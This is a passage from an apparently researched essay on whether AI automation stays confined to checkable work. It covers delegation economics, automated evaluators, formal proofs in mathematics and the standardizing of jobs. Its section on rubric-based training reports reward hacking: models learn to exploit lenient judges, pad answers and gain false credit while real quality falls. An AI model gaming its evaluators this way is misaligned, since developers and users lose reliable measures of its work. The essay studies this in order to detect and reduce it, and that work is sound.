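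The index shows what the learning argument implies but doesn't test whether the argument is right. The scoring model was told that reinforcement learning works best on tasks with verifiable outcomes, so high scores for such tasks were built in. Two other language models ranked occupations almost identically (correlations of about 0.97), but they were given the same instructions and may have the same biases. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't yet compared the scores with actual adoption, which also depends on wages, the law, and whether a task is common enough to repay the cost of building a training environment.

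Equal weighting is another difficulty, because verification makes up only an eighth of the index. A task with the lowest possible rating for verification and the highest for everything else would score 87.5, above every occupation in the table, though such a task is unlikely because the ratings tend to rise and fall together. Marriage and family therapists score a few points above the median occupation, even though the scoring instructions list contested professional judgment as the hardest thing to verify and the paper's example of it is the outcome of psychotherapy. The zeros for physical work presumably pull the median down.

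### An order of automation or a lasting limit

If AI learns checkable work first, people might keep the rest for good, or only for longer. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build a model of the economy that bears on this. Every time someone performs a task, whether a person or a machine, the work leaves data that developers can use for training. The productivity of AI at task $i$ is

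$$\psi_i = f_i\, D_i^{\eta}$$

where $D_i$ is the stock of data on that task and $\eta$, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra data stops helping. The factor $f_i$ measures how much AI gains from the data. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that easily verified tasks have a higher $f_i$, because each unit of work yields more that a model can learn from. Whichever is cheaper, AI or a person, does the task.

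Suppose one task has half the $f_i$ of another, $\eta$ is one half, and the economy always spends the same share of its income on each task. In the long run, the harder task has a quarter as much data, and AI is a quarter as productive at it. But AI's productivity still grows without limit at both tasks, and AI eventually takes over both. If the stock of machines doesn't grow, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks as a power of time, which is slower than any constant percentage a year. AI could do the last tasks too, but people keep them because they are cheaper than the computing power that would replace them.

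In this model, some work can stay with people permanently if the economy can easily substitute one task for another and data on one task doesn't help with others. Investment then concentrates on tasks that already have a lot of data, and the rest never catch up. If data on one task does help with others, even through a long chain of related tasks, AI ends up doing everything.

So the learning argument, in its most careful economic form, supports an order in which tasks will be automated more than a lasting limit on which tasks can be. But the model leaves out the case that matters most for the first view, because Farboodi and colleagues assume that $f_i$ never falls to zero or close to it, so every task leaves data AI can learn from. A company's past strategy decisions are data too, but if nobody knows which of them were good, it isn't clear that having more of them would help.

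### Handing over only what can be checked

Even if AI became good at work nobody can check, an organization would have no way of knowing this and would take a risk by relying on AI for such work.

Suppose a firm that needs a market analysis can hire an analyst, who charges $500 and makes a serious mistake 1% of the time, or use an AI system, which costs $10 and makes one 5% of the time. If each mistake costs the firm $20,000, the analyst costs $700 on average and the unchecked AI system $1,010. With a $100 check that catches every mistake, the AI system costs about $110, so the firm should use it. If the check costs $800, the firm should hire the analyst. If nobody can check market analyses, the firm doesn't know the 5% figure, because it could only have learned it by checking earlier analyses.

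*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), gives the fullest account of how to delegate on this principle. They accept that the cost of monitoring may make people the cheaper choice for high-consequence work. Their central safety rule is "contract-first decomposition", under which a principal delegates a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome would be too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, the principal keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test. Each piece then goes to an agent under a contract that states the requirement, how the principal will verify it, and the penalty for a breach.

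A company moving its billing to new software can't verify the whole move in one step, but it can check some parts separately. One AI agent can convert the customer records, and a program can compare every old balance with the new one. Another agent can rewrite the invoice calculations, which the company can test against last year's invoices. Somebody also has to decide which customers' informal discounts to keep. No test exists for that decision, and splitting it up only produces smaller decisions that can't be tested either.

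Tomašev and colleagues offer several ways to handle such a piece. The principal can mark it for a person, either because AI agents are unreliable at it or because the field requires human judgment. For a matter of taste, such as a logo design, a person can explain what they want over several rounds of feedback. If an agent takes on subjective work, it first puts down a deposit. The principal then has a fixed period to dispute the result, and a panel of human experts or AI agents settles disputes that an automatic procedure can't. An error found later lowers the agent's reputation.

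A good reputation lets an agent work with less supervision, but in this framework the agent earns that reputation through verified results on earlier work. Checks on some jobs can therefore reduce the checking needed on later ones, but an agent can't build a reputation where nobody has verified anything. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy tasks.

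How much supervision an AI needs depends on whether its work can be checked, but also on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. An agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that sends it, although the quality of the writing is equally hard to measure. A sensible version of the first view is therefore that AI will have some freedom on uncheckable work when mistakes are minor and reversible, and that its autonomy will be limited where they are serious or permanent.

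*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal, partly for markets of AI agents that barely exist yet, so it is evidence of what careful people recommend, not of what organizations do. Software engineers, who have gone further with AI agents than most, describe something similar. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Verification* that current models write code well enough that the main difficulty is knowing whether it is correct, and that an agent with no way to verify its work is "essentially guessing". In Osmani's account, a person remains responsible for what the team releases, but reviews both the code changes and the evidence that the code works.

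Checks may also save less human work than the trust argument implies. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) simulates how much human effort AI-assisted work needs. Effort is lowest for routine, checkable work, such as ordinary code with tests, and highest for novel work that is hard to verify. Better verification reduces the effort, but if a task contains anything new, the effort still grows in proportion to its size. These results depend on the paper's modeling assumptions about how people and AI share the work.

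### AI in the easily measured job

Contract-first decomposition leads to a division of tasks much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's, based on how easy the tasks are to measure. The AI system gets the measurable work and, because the principal judges the result, considerable freedom in how to do it, like the contractors in Holmström's lecture slides. The people who do the remaining work are like employees on a fixed wage.

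Holmstrom and Milgrom separate the tasks because a strong bonus on one would draw effort away from the other, while Tomašev and colleagues do so because the principal otherwise couldn't tell whether to accept the work. A version of the bonus problem may still arise in training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 result to AI, with the system's designer as the principal. If the comparison holds, a model trained heavily on the measured part of a mixed job will tend to neglect the rest, which gives an organization one more reason to assign it only the measured part.

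Dividing the work this way has a drawback that the 1991 model leaves out. People learn to judge difficult cases partly by doing routine ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI takes the routine work, people will remain accountable for the outcome but lose the experience they need to step in, or even to judge the work accurately. They suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an AI agent could have done, to keep their skills up. A firm under pressure to cut costs may not want to pay for that.

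### What this view predicts

On the first view, better models alone won't bring much more autonomy on hard-to-check work. A firm might switch to a far more capable system and still have a person review every strategy paper, because the new system doesn't make it easier to tell whether the strategy is right. People who expect automated grading to remove this limit disagree. They think the firm will need the reviewer only until automated graders are good enough.

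The view also implies that organizations will leave hard-to-measure work roughly as it is and keep people doing it. If they instead replace it with work they can measure, as when a school cuts open-ended projects in favor of exercises that software can mark, AI will spread well beyond the work that is checkable today. When open-ended research takes years to judge, people would choose its direction under the first view, whereas those who favor wide delegation under uncertainty would let AI agents choose and wait for the outcome. The view's prediction also depends on firms that skip checks losing enough from mistakes that their rivals don't copy them. If competition forces firms to use AI without checks, the prediction will be wrong even if the view's advice is sound.

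The two arguments lead to different conclusions about the old billing system with no tests. AI systems have had plenty of practice at programming, so the learning argument gives no reason to keep them off this system. Under the trust argument, the company should write tests first or have a programmer read every change. If companies commonly let agents work on such systems unreviewed, then AI has been kept to checkable work so far mostly because it lacks ability at other work, and its autonomy will spread as that ability improves.

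## Second view: the limit will recede as checking gets cheaper

People who hold the second view agree that organizations will mostly delegate work they can check. They expect more work to become checkable, because a check that is too expensive today may cost very little in a few years.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose an AI system gets a piece of work right with probability $p$. Correct work is worth $V$ to the principal, and an error that the principal accepts costs $L$. A check costs $k$ and catches a share $d$ of the errors, which the principal then throws away. On average, the principal gains

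$$pV - (1-p)(1-d)L - k$$

Let the system be right nine times in ten, with $V = 10$ and $L = 100$:

| Check | Cost $k$ | Share of errors caught $d$ | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A person | 10 | 0.8 | −3 |
| An automated evaluator | 1 | 0.5 | +3 |
| An automated evaluator with the system's own blind spots | 1 | 0.1 | −1 |

A principal who doesn't delegate gets zero, so delegating is worthwhile only in the third row. The human check catches most errors, but it saves an average of 8 per piece of work and costs 10. The automated evaluator saves only 5 but costs 1. In general, a check is worth having if its expected saving, $(1-p)\,d\,L$, is greater than its cost, $k$. The AI system is equally reliable in all four rows, so a cheaper check alone can move a task from people to AI.

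The formula doesn't account for good work that the check wrongly rejects. If the automated evaluator rejected a tenth of the good work, the gain would fall from 3 to 2.1. The formula also implies that checks matter less as AI systems improve. When the system is 98% reliable, the automated evaluator breaks even, and above that the principal does better without it. As with the market analyses, though, the principal can learn that the system is that reliable only from earlier checks.

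The fourth row describes the main danger. An AI evaluator has probably learned from much the same text as the system it grades, so it may miss the same errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. They also think human checking can't keep pace with AI output, so they see no easy solution. Adding more evaluators helps only if they fail on different work. Two evaluators that each catch half the errors independently will together catch three quarters, for an average gain of 4.5. If both catch the same half, the second catches nothing new and the gain is 2.

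### How automated evaluators work

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. It takes almost no effort to repeat, but it covers only the cases its author thought of, and the software's maintainers may still reject code that passes every test.

A proof checker needs mathematics written in a formal language so that it can trace every step back to the axioms. Lean is the proof checker that mathematicians use most. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

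For essays, medical advice and most other writing, developers increasingly use a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for one particular task. A language model acts as the judge and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The usual score is a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever, and the rubric has four criteria. The answer should explain when to seek urgent care (weight 1.0), ask the baby's age (0.7), mention fluids (0.3) and avoid recommending aspirin (0.9). An answer that meets only the urgent care and aspirin criteria scores 1.9 out of 2.9, the same as an answer that meets every criterion except the one about urgent care.

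Developers can also train a reward model to judge answers. They collect pairs of answers, have experts or other people choose the better one in each pair, and train the model to predict the choices. It can then score new answers without a checklist. However, training it requires many comparisons, and it tends to learn superficial features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting.

### Training on rubrics outside mathematics and code

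The second view depends on rubrics working as training scores, because without them AI systems will have little way to practise work that has no answer key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a language model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items. A small model then practised by writing 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them with the rubric.

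The best version beat a model trained on a bare 1-to-10 rating from the judge, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is more convincing because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the model may have gained some of the 31% by learning what GPT-4o-mini rewards.

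Gunjal and colleagues also compared ways of writing the rubrics, testing the trained models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training. Models trained on physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Models trained on machine-written rubrics did about as well, at 35.9%, when the rubrics were generated using a reference answer, but scored only 32.0% when they weren't. So developers can automate rubric writing, but they still benefit from starting with an expert's answer.

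A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) on following complicated instructions used 402 prompts, with an average of about seven expert-checked criteria each. On the 81 prompts reserved for validation, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so padding doesn't explain the higher scores. The same 81 prompts helped to select the best version of the model, which probably inflates the result a little.

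### How closely model judges agree with experts

The best model judges now agree with experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a panel of three leading models from different companies with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to criteria the answer meets and criteria it fails. Human graders in similar studies agree with each other about as much.

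Cheaper judges vary much more. Mahmoud and colleagues compared five candidates with the panel's majority verdict:

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrongly credited, medicine | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% |
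| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% |

All five were too generous more often than too strict, and the weakest was almost never too strict. Being too generous does more harm in the checking formula, because the loss from accepting an error is ten times the value of a good piece of work.

High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge catches errors. If 90% of the work is good, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its $d$ is zero. (On macro-F1 it would score only about 47.)

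Agreement also depends heavily on the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that giving judge models a rubric made them better at telling a practitioner-approved answer from a deliberately altered one, and that small models benefited most. But judges using the same rubric don't always agree. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a study in which three leading models used one rubric to label how exposed work tasks are to AI. The models agreed on only 57–73% of the labels, and the highest average exposure score was more than three times the lowest.

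Judges also have known biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for long answers, flattery, and assurances that the answer is good. It treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random error, and a model can raise the bias term by writing longer and more flattering answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a cruder fault in medical tasks, which it calls vacuous credit, where judges give high marks on a criterion even when the answer lacks the required information.

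All these measurements depend on someone knowing the right verdict. It was possible to measure how well a cheap judge imitates physicians because physicians could say which medical answers were good. The right verdict on a company's strategy papers may not be known for years, and by then the company will be using different models and judges. Cheap evaluators can therefore replace expensive checks more easily than they can supply checks that never existed. The second view is strongest for work such as routine medical advice or contract review, where experts can judge the result but charge a lot to do so.

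### What training does to a judge's accuracy

A judge can also become less accurate on ordinary work once a model trains against it. Suppose the judge can detect half the errors of the earlier system, which makes errors 10% of the time. Training on the judge's score removes the errors it detects, which lowers the error rate to 5% and raises the value of unchecked delegation from −1 to 4.5. But the judge can't detect any of the remaining errors, so it is useless as a check on this system. If training also makes those errors twice as common, because they score well, the error rate returns to 10% and the value to −1, even though the judge finds no errors.

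To measure how often this happens, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress was false by the end of training. The medical model's HealthBench score also peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

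With the strong judge, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, and HealthBench scores kept improving to the end. This supports the second view, because better judges made training work better. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but when Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the wrongly credited criteria by type, the proportions were nearly the same for both judges. Both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without saying it, or touched on the right topic. This similarity fits the worry about shared blind spots.

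A separate problem remained even when the judge applied the rubric well. In medicine, the panel compared the model's answers before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher on completeness, but 0.85 points lower on factual correctness, 1.1 lower on relevance and 2.9 lower on conciseness.

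The reason is probably what the rubrics left out. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being accurate or avoiding a fault. Rubric authors can list the facts an answer should include far more easily than all the ways it might mislead. This is distortion as defined in the incentive models, and more accurate grading doesn't remove it. Mahmoud and colleagues present the explanation as a correlation, and their panel is made up of models, so clinicians might disagree with its verdicts.

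*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal and traced part of it to adding up the rubric's points. After training, a small medical model met more of the rubric's criteria, and its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria written by physicians and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required the answer not to bury the advice to see a doctor.

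The experimenters found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the rubric score changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. If a model gets the same reward for a reminder to drink water as for a hard diagnosis, it will learn to favor easy items like the reminder.

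Shortening the answers by 42% didn't help, and neither did switching to another company's judge. Grouping the criteria and awarding points for a group only when the model met all of them did help. With a further rule that voided a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care, the physicians' score recovered to 36.8 while the rubric score rose to 35.0. The physicians' score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, which was partly due to cautious answers that left out much of what the rubrics required.

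The damage did not appear in every domain. In creative and other writing, two model judges working without a rubric picked the trained model almost every time. In science, one judge picked the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other picked it in about 90%. A developer who used only one of these judges would have been confident in the result, whichever judge it was.

Developers have several ways to slow the decay. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects it by grading the model during training with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another company. A constant bias inflates the training judge's scores by the same amount throughout, but if those scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor*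 (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. It also cites Gao and colleagues, who had found the same pattern by 2023. Beyond a certain point, more training against a learned reward model lowered the score from a better one.

Most of these experiments used small models, often with cheap judges, so leading developers may do better. They would still need rubrics that cover everything that matters, and by definition nobody has managed to write criteria for the hard-to-measure part of a job.

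### Mathematics: the best case for cheap checking

Mathematics has gone furthest in the direction the second view predicts. People once had to translate written proofs into formal language by hand. Hales writes that this took about 20 work-years for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers.

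When OpenAI released its model's attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In October the company published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. A worker who succeeds that rarely is useful only if someone can cheaply sort the successes from the failures. With $p = 0.09$ and $V = 10$, a check that catches every error makes delegation worthwhile if it costs less than 0.9 per problem.

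About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A proof checker catches this kind of mistake, which a tired reader can miss. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found in the first day, and more than half of the manuscripts had no formal proof to rule out others.

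Proof checkers occasionally have bugs, and Lean's September release notes (2026) list three that AI testing had found and the developers had fixed. A more common problem is that the checker confirms a proof of whatever statement it receives, which may not be the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The formal version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

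Someone who knows Lean can spot this mistake at a glance, but other statements take far longer to read. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't yet in Mathlib. To be sure of the statement in an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a person would have to read only about 5,600 lines of definitions, out of more than 250,000 lines of supporting code. But Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully.

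For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, while its code proves a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI never said the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper had Lean code might assume that a computer had checked its main result.

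Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may not match the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can repair or replace a faulty argument. The formal proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. This is a problem mainly for readers who want to learn the argument, not just whether the theorem is true. The paper also proves that no algorithm can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text, but we can infer little from this about how often translation fails in practice.

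Checking in mathematics therefore takes much less work now that it is split into two jobs. A program checks the proof with almost no human effort, and a person checks that the statement and its definitions are the intended ones. In the formula, $d$ is close to 1 for mistakes in the proof and zero for mistakes in the statement. The person's job may shrink as Mathlib grows, because people have already checked Mathlib's definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, favor a large, coordinated effort to formalize the subject, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

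A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. In the October release, mathematicians had mostly made that judgment beforehand, since the model worked on problems they had left open. Some mathematicians still objected to the results. A group that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI complained that nobody had asked for the work and called for a return to science centered on human understanding, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). If mathematicians want proofs mainly to help them understand the subject, a correct proof that nobody can follow is worth much less to them than its passing the checker would suggest.

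## Third view: organizations will standardize work, measure it and then automate it

The first two views concern whether anyone can check work as it is. People who hold the third view think organizations can also redesign a job until its results are easy to measure. It is hard to measure whether a chef's daily specials are good, but a chain that sells the same burger in every town can weigh the patty and time the fryer.

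Catalini and colleagues think companies can industrialize any task they can reduce to a metric, however complex or prestigious the work used to be. They also expect AI to make more work measurable by turning unstructured information into data.

### From a job to a procedure

Suppose an electricity company employs clerks who read customers' letters about their bills, decide what to do and write back. The company could automate the job in five steps:

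1. Divide the task. One clerk sorts the letters, another looks up the accounts, another decides on refunds and another writes the replies.
2. Fix the inputs and outputs. Customers now choose from a list of complaint types on a form, and the clerk has to pick one of six outcomes.
3. Set tolerances. A refund must be within $5 of the amount the policy gives, and the reply must go out within two days.
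4. Record performance. The company logs every form, every decision and every follow-up complaint.
5. Replace the worker. A developer trains an AI system on the log, and the company checks its refunds against the policy.

The other four steps make the last one fairly easy. Once every case has the same form, a developer can generate as many practice cases as it likes, and once there are tolerances, a program can score the attempts. These are roughly Karpathy's conditions for reinforcement learning, which the original job didn't meet.

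Standardizing also spreads the cost of training over more cases. If a training environment costs $2 million to build and saves $20 per case, it needs 100,000 cases to break even. Ten companies that each handle 20,000 cases in their own way would each fall short of that, but if they all adopted the same form and rules, they could share one environment for 200,000 cases.

But the form has changed the job. A customer who wrote a letter might have mentioned that her husband had just died and that he used to deal with the bills, and a good clerk would have phoned her. The form has no box for this. The company's records will show that the new process is cheaper and just as accurate, because nobody recorded the phone calls. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer gives the unmeasured part of a job to another worker, but here nobody does it anymore.

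### Babbage's calculators and Taylor's stopwatch

In the 1790s, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables for his government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and a second group worked out the starting values. Between sixty and eighty people then filled in the rest by adding and subtracting, which was all the arithmetic most of them knew. The second group could check the finished sheets without redoing all the sums.

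The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could do the adding and subtracting, and designed the Difference Engine to do it. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), he argued more generally that dividing work, whether mental or mechanical, lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs. Prony's project fits the third view well, since he divided the work decades before anyone tried to mechanize it. But Babbage never finished the engine, so having a simple, checkable job to do was not enough to make it practical.

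Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, concentrated on the middle steps. In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), he told managers to find workers who were especially good at a job, break their work into elementary motions, and time each motion with a stopwatch. The managers should then drop the wasted motions and combine the quickest ones into a standard method. Taylor wanted them to collect workers' unwritten traditional knowledge and reduce it to rules and formulas. He mostly used the results to get more work out of people, with higher pay for those who met the standard. People can keep doing standardized work for a long time if they cost less than a machine.

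### The Hand and Machine Labor survey

The best data on how work changed as machines arrived come from a survey the US Congress ordered in 1894. Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, had his staff find pairs of establishments that made the same product, one by hand and one with machines, and record how long each step took. They matched the steps within each pair and scaled the times to the same quantity of goods. The 1899 report covered 626 pairs in manufacturing but was too complicated for Wright's office to summarize. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized the survey and found that the machine method cut total working time about sevenfold on average.

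They also sorted the factory tasks by how they related to the old hand tasks:

| Origin of the factory task | Share using steam or water power |
|---|---|
| Same as a hand task | 47% |
| One of several tasks split from a single hand task | 62% |
| Several hand tasks rearranged into several others | 66% |
| Several hand tasks combined into one | 81% |
| No hand counterpart | 37% |

So factories used power more often on tasks that they had reorganized, as the third view predicts. But power was most common where they had combined tasks rather than divided them. One heavy-duty sewing machine, for example, did in one operation what a shoemaker had done in two, with a different awl for each. In cases like this, the machine probably determined how the factory organized the work. The survey can't show whether reorganization or mechanization usually came first, because it compares different establishments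 and doesn't follow any of them over time.

Machines accounted for only part of the time saved. In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) compared 4,405 matched steps in hand and factory production, 55% of which used power in the factory. On average, a step took 17% as long in the factory as by hand. Power explained about a third of this difference, or about a quarter after correcting for the likelihood that owners mechanized the steps where they expected to save most. Finer division of labor accounted for another 16%, although this estimate is only a correlation. In *Deskilling*, a related paper, Atack and colleagues attribute 7–15% of the loss of craft skill to powered machinery. The reorganization of work is an obvious candidate for explaining the rest.

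To make their correction, Atack and colleagues had a specialist in the history of technology classify the activities named in the survey by whether it was feasible to mechanize them by 1900. The specialist classed cutting, sewing and stitching as feasible, but not overseeing, finishing and marking, because these depended heavily on judgment and varied from case to case. These factories therefore standardized much of their work, but not all of it.

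Factory production also created work. A third of the factory tasks had no counterpart in hand production, and about a fifth of these were supervision, inspection and similar jobs, which factories needed because no single worker was responsible for the finished product. In one garden rake factory, inspection and supervision took 24 minutes per dozen rakes, ten times as long as cutting the iron to size. If AI follows the same pattern, dividing a job into measurable pieces will leave people with more checking and coordinating to do, at least until organizations automate those tasks too.

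### Recording office work

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give three examples of AI developers and other companies turning office work into training material. For the first, they cite Stephanie Palazzolo's September 2025 article in The Information, which reported that OpenAI expects the entire economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", with AI systems training on recordings of professionals at work. This is a reported expectation, so we can't infer from it how much recording OpenAI has done.

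Their second example is Meta, whose program is much better documented. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta told US employees in April that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and take occasional snapshots of their screens. The memo gave the narrow purpose of helping models with things they did badly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. But Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that Meta was working toward agents that do most of the work while people direct and review them. He wanted the agents to see where people had felt the need to step in, so they could do better next time.

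A model can learn from a log of keystrokes to imitate how people use a computer, which may be all that Meta needed for dropdown menus. But the log doesn't show how good the employee's decisions were, so Meta would need something more to train a model that makes better ones.

Employees couldn't opt out of the program at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap it. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that the data would help replace them. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that in June Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Meta had paused the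 whole program by June 22.

Two months later the program was still suspended. Meta said that participation would be optional if it returned, and hasn't said whether it trained any model on the data. This was a failure of consent and data security, so we can't infer much from it about whether recordings are useful for training, but it shows that recording can depend on workers' cooperation, and in some places on the law. A law professor told Reuters that European law would probably prohibit such monitoring.

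For the third example, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite Kevin Roose's June 2025 New York Times article about a startup that wants to automate white-collar jobs. Such startups simulate a workplace on a virtual computer with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser. An AI system can attempt the same working day thousands of times, and the developer can reset everything after each attempt.

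The developer also knows the right answers, because it made up the problems. If the developer plants twelve wrong invoices in the simulated inbox, a program can count how many the AI finds, whereas a real accounts department has no list of the errors it has missed. The simulated job is therefore a standardized version of the real one from the start. An AI that does well in the simulation may still struggle in a real office, which would give the employer a reason to make the office more like the simulation.

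Developers also have experts write rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench. Each criterion records a small piece of what an expert learned in practice, and the developer can keep using it without the expert.

### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues call the likely result for the expert the "codifier's curse". Experts are valuable because they can handle cases that AI systems can't. But each time an expert corrects a system or grades its work, they leave a record of how to handle the case, and developers can train the next system on it. Catalini and colleagues express this in an equation for the growth of codified knowledge:

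$$\dot{K} = \delta K\,(T_{nm} + T_m)_{R\&D} + \beta\, T_{nm}$$

$K$ is everything people have recorded, both public science and companies' private data. $T_{nm}$ is the time people spend on work that nobody has yet learned to measure, such as judging unusual cases, and $T_m$ is the time they spend on measurable work. The first term is deliberate research, which builds on existing knowledge at a rate $\delta$. The second is a by-product of experts doing their jobs, and $\beta$ is the share of it that digital systems capture. An employer who starts logging every correction raises $\beta$, so the expert gives away more knowledge in the same hours of work.

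Experts would be better off as a group if they kept their knowledge to themselves, but Catalini and colleagues argue that they can't, because each of them gains by selling it. Suppose 100 specialists each expect to earn $500,000 over the rest of their careers. A developer offers each of them $50,000 to write rubrics, and each set of rubrics lowers every specialist's future earnings by $4,000. Whatever the others do, each specialist gains $46,000 by accepting. If all 100 accept, each ends up with $150,000 instead of $500,000.

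The argument is weaker where experts can act together. Meta's employees shared an employer and could organize a petition, although it won them very little before the leak. Specialists who sell their knowledge separately, in many countries, would find it much harder to hold out.

The curse is also a theoretical mechanism, and its strength depends on how much of an expert's knowledge is recorded. A correction shows what the expert changed, but often not why. Even a willing expert will leave out whatever they can't put into words. New kinds of cases also keep arising in many jobs, and experts retain their advantage if these arrive faster than developers can learn from the old ones.

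### What standardizing throws away

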